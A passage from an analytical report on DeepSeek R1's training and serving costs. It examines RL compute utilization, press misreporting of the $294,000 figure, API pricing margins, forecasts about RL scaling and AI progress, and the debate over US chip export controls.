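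The price check also failed, because the retail price was not an upper limit on the cost of generating text during training. At V3's original price, 21 to 43 billion tokens would have cost a customer $23,000 to $47,000, while DeepSeek's chip time cost $202,000. Updating the model accounts for some of the difference, but by Erdil's count it takes only as much arithmetic as generating the text.

This low utilization is also evidence that DeepSeek did not understate its hours. As with V3, if DeepSeek had hidden chip time, the reported hours would look too few for the work. Instead, R1-Zero's reported hours were enough for many times the arithmetic its settings required.

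Estimates of RL costs still vary widely in the utilization they assume. In March 2026, Denain and Wu assumed lower utilization for RL than for pre-training because RL consists largely of generating text. Their main text gives a range of 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. Measured as they did, against the H800's BF16 peak, R1-Zero's utilization was about 2% to 3.5%, which fits the appendix but is well below the main text's range. At $2 an hour, the main text's range implies that R1-Zero's computation cost $18,000 to $142,000, which is too low. The appendix's range implies $35,000 to $708,000, which includes the true figure but doesn't narrow it down much.

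Erdil had argued that RL must be much cheaper than pre-training because utilization as low as 5% was unrealistic. Utilization turned out to be even lower, but RL was still much cheaper because the run was so small. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of V3's pre-training compute. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), put the training after V3 at about 5% of the total. Both percentages compare GPU-hours. In FLOP, R1-Zero's RL was only 0.2% to 0.4% of pre-training, and the difference matters when using R1 to forecast how far RL can grow.

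### The $294,000 headline

Many readers took the new figure for the whole cost of R1. A Reuters report carried by CTV News said that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training the model, and did not mention what V3 had cost. It also described the training as 80 hours on 512 chips, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to $82,000, the cost of the last stage alone. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* also presented $294,000 as the full cost, and suggested that trial-and-error learning was why DeepSeek could spend so little. But the RL was done in addition to pre-training and could not replace it. The Nature news report that Scientific American republished correctly explained that the $294,000 was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

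DeepSeek's two published totals, $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for the later training, add up to about $5.9 million. That includes about $10,000 for post-training the V3 chat model, which was not a step in R1's own training. Leaving it out doesn't change the rounded total.

The omission exaggerated the contrast with American companies. Reuters compared the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million, which makes OpenAI's spending look at least 340 times as large as DeepSeek's. But Altman was talking about the kind of training that produced V3-Base, and compared with $5.9 million, OpenAI's spending was at least 17 times as large.

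## What was concluded about prices, reasoning progress and export controls

### Why R1 was so much cheaper to use

R1 was cheap for customers as well as for DeepSeek. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens when OpenAI was charging $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. In the Epoch AI post, Erdil attributed most of the difference to profit margins. Erdil thought OpenAI was charging far more than o1 cost to run, while DeepSeek was selling R1 close to cost. Erdil doubted that R1 was inherently more efficient than o1 but couldn't rule it out.

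Erdil had no cost data from either company. In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving V3 and R1 to users. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* reported 608 billion input tokens, of which DeepSeek had already processed and stored 56.3%, and 168 billion output tokens. Those tokens would have brought in about $562,000 at R1's list prices.

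| Type of token | Number in 24 hours | R1 price per million | Revenue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, already stored | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Input, new | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |

The service ran on about 227 servers with eight H800s each. At $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day. Headlines such as ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* gave the profit as a percentage of cost. Companies usually state a profit margin as a percentage of revenue, and by that measure it was 85%.

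By DeepSeek's figures, a server that rents for $16 an hour could generate 14,800 output tokens per second, so a million output tokens cost about $0.30. R1's list price was seven times that, so Erdil was wrong to think that DeepSeek priced R1 near the cost of running it. That was closer to true of V3, which costs the same to run as R1 and had a discounted price of $0.30.

DeepSeek's actual revenue was also far below $562,000 a day. The company gave most of its services away, charged less for V3 than for R1, and offered discounts at night. It may therefore have earned little overall from serving its models, even though R1's list price allowed a large profit margin.

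Margins alone probably can't explain o1's price either. The Information reported that at the end of 2024 OpenAI kept 52% of its revenue after the cost of running its models for paying users, according to Fortune (2025). That margin makes the price about twice the running cost, which explains only a factor of two out of 27. The 52% is an average over all of OpenAI's paid products, and o1 may have earned much more. But OpenAI's margin on o1's output would have been 99.5% if o1 had been as cheap to run as R1, so o1 probably also cost a good deal more to run.

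On June 10, 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3, o1's more capable successor, from $40 to $8 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). The new price was less than four times R1's. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, described o3 as the "same exact model" and attributed the price cut to improvements in the software that served it.

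Erdil had expected competition from DeepSeek to hurt American companies' margins. Prices did fall, but OpenAI's margin rose to 70% by October 2025, so its costs must have fallen faster than its revenue per unit of work. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% three weeks after launch, to $1.20 per million output tokens. OpenAI again credited efficiency, though Axios also pointed to cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download.

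### Forecasts based on cheap reinforcement learning

If about $1 million of RL could turn V3 into a model near o1's level, larger companies could afford to spend a hundred times as much. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working to raise their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

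Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in a post for Epoch AI, using Erdil's figure of $1 million, which was small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that leading laboratories often spent on pre-training a model. R1-Zero's scores had kept rising as its RL continued, and Barnett expected much better results once companies increased their RL budgets by a few orders of magnitude.

In another post for Epoch AI, Erdil forecast faster progress in 2025, and not only because of RL. Erdil argued that companies had mostly trained models with about as much computation as GPT-4 since its release in March 2023, and had improved them through better algorithms and data. Erdil expected the next models to use over ten times as much computation as GPT-4, and perhaps a hundred times as much for RL. On a high estimate of algorithmic progress, the computation needed for a given result halves every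 five months. At that rate, a tenfold increase in computation is worth about 17 months of better algorithms. Adding the 10 months left in the year gave 27 months' worth of progress by the end of 2025, more than in all the time since GPT-4's release.

A year later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of trend to four measures of ability and checked how well each trend predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: a general index, a mathematics index, and the length of software task a model can complete half the time. The best fit overall was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration,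 but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Erdil was therefore right that progress would speed up, at least in mathematics and programming, though partly wrong about the cause. Erdil had expected much of the gain to come from larger models, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes "markedly little progress" in scaling up pre-training. OpenAI made one tenfold increase, for GPT-4.5, and then quietly retired the model. Epoch's study can't show how much of the acceleration came from RL, because companies also began letting models think for longer at about the same time.

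Some of Erdil's specific predictions were too optimistic. Erdil's median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software faults, was 90% at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81%. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 75%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the first three tiers. Erdil was too pessimistic about long tasks, expecting little improvement in models' ability to stay coherent over them, but the length of the software tasks they could complete grew faster than before.

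Barnett's main forecast was about mathematics, where software can check formal proofs with little compute, giving RL a reliable reward. Barnett gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would outperform top human mathematicians at proving theorems. To qualify, the AI would have to correctly prove or disprove arbitrary statements within 30 days, at a higher average rate than any individual mathematician.

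The deadline for Barnett's forecast is still a year away. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in its mathematics index fits the forecast, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a version of the company's model achieved a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These tests use problems with known solutions, while Barnett's terms cover arbitrary statements, so the results can't show whether the forecast will come true.

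### When RL would run into the compute limit

In a May 2025 post for Epoch AI, Josh You considered how long the compute used for RL could keep growing so quickly. OpenAI had indicated that o3 took ten times as much training compute as o1, and had released o3 only four months after o1. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would soon match the compute used in the largest training runs, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, it could grow no faster than training compute as a whole, which was growing about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow.

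The date when RL would catch up depended on how much computation it was already using. OpenAI hadn't published o1's figure, so Josh You used R1, which had similar benchmark scores, as a stand-in. Erdil had estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ from there requires a 170-fold increase, or 2.2 tenfold steps. At three to five months per step, that would take 7 to 11 months, which fits the post's conclusion that RL would probably catch up by 2026.

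The settings DeepSeek later disclosed imply 50 to 100 times less computation than Erdil had estimated. Starting that much lower adds 1.7 to 2 tenfold steps and delays the meeting by about 5 to 10 months. In chip time, which is what companies pay for, the delay would be 2 to 3.5 months, because Erdil's estimate of R1-Zero's GPU-hours was only about five times too high.

Josh You also relied on figures for other models. Nvidia had used 140,000 H100-hours on RL for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model. Josh You converted this to roughly 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilization, which now looks much too high. If Nvidia's run was as inefficient as R1-Zero's, it took only about 10²² FLOP. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed under 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, but it had first learned from examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so it was a poor guide to what o1 had needed. Josh You also cited Amodei's remark about $1 million,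 and warned that companies might run short of suitable problems before they ran short of chips.

At least one company claimed to have reached the limit almost immediately. In July 2025, xAI announced in *Grok 4* that it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that this was ten times the RL compute xAI had used for Grok 3. xAI didn't publish a FLOP count, and R1-Zero's low utilization shows that an RL run can occupy many chips while doing relatively little arithmetic.

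Other developers have moved toward RL. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek credited expanded post-training for the performance of its December 2025 model. Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis wrote in January that increases in RL compute were producing major gains. In May 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on a Chinese base model, Kimi K2.5. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reported that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute. RL's share must be somewhat lower, because Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes additional pre-training.

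Companies are also spending heavily on suitable problems. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the tasks and simulated workplaces used to train models. Josh You was right about the direction and roughly right about the speed, but most laboratories don't publish enough to show when, or whether, their RL caught up with pre-training.

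### The argument over export controls

Erdil's post doesn't discuss export controls. Other people drew conclusions about them from R1's low cost, and came to opposite views.

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, a Brookings commentary published on January 29, 2025, argued that the controls had backfired because scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to find efficient methods that American companies, with plenty of chips, had less reason to look for. It predicted that China would eventually make its own advanced chips and would then have both the hardware and the better methods. It also pointed to a black market in restricted chips and to Chinese companies' ability to use chips in other countries without importing them. The commentary recommended more domestic investment and a lighter approach to controls.

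Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, published the opposite argument the same day. He accepted the $6 million figure for V3 but denied that it was a breakthrough in cost. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the American models by the equivalent of another twofold difference in cost. On those estimates, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much, so the saving was smaller than expected.

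R1 impressed Amodei less than V3 did. RL for reasoning was so new that small budgets still produced large gains, so the industry was at a temporary "crossover point" where several companies could make good reasoning models. Amodei expected this to end quickly as spending rose, and expected companies to put any savings from better methods into training stronger models instead of buying fewer chips. Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Export controls could decide whether China had that many. Amodei argued that a country might smuggle $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

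The cost estimate supports some facts behind both arguments. DeepSeek trained V3 on a modest number of H800s, so the early controls did not stop a Chinese company from training a strong model. R1's RL was even cheaper than Erdil thought, which fits Amodei's account of a crossover point. But the cost of one run doesn't show whether the controls helped or hurt DeepSeek overall. DeepSeek did have to work around the H800's slower links, as the Brookings argument would suggest, but it might have made the same improvements, or better ones, with unrestricted chips.

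The estimate is also a poor measure of how useful large numbers of chips are. Training V3 and R1 would have taken only about two and a half days on the 50,000 chips that Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek had access to. Export controls can restrict a laboratory's other work even when they leave it enough chips for a final training run.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked more directly at whether efficiency can make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined. Companies with less compute can invent better methods, copy those of the leaders, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. According to the post, training on outputs helps most and might reduce the computation needed by several times, but all three together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. The evidence was limited,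 as the post acknowledged. For example, it compares a figure of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 with a guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The R1 figure matches V3's pre-training plus Erdil's overestimate of the RL, but the correction to 3.3 × 10²⁴ is small compared with the uncertainty about o1.

### How far behind China was

Erdil guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency, based on a comparison of V3 with their models. Amodei wrote that V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. The estimates are similar, although Erdil was judging training efficiency and Amodei was judging capability.

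Later measurements have stayed in that range. Epoch AI estimates, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek said its V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. By April 2026, Epoch had found no large change in the gap. Several companies have therefore been able to make good reasoning models for longer than Amodei expected. Epoch still thought the gap might widen as American companies opened much larger data centers, and quoted Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that it may already be "actually widening".

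In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because export controls limited Chinese companies' access to chips and China was behind in making its own. Chinese companies could still get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power through the cloud, as the Brookings commentary had described. Epoch AI was less certain about the longer run, when China would have a better chance of catching up in chip production.
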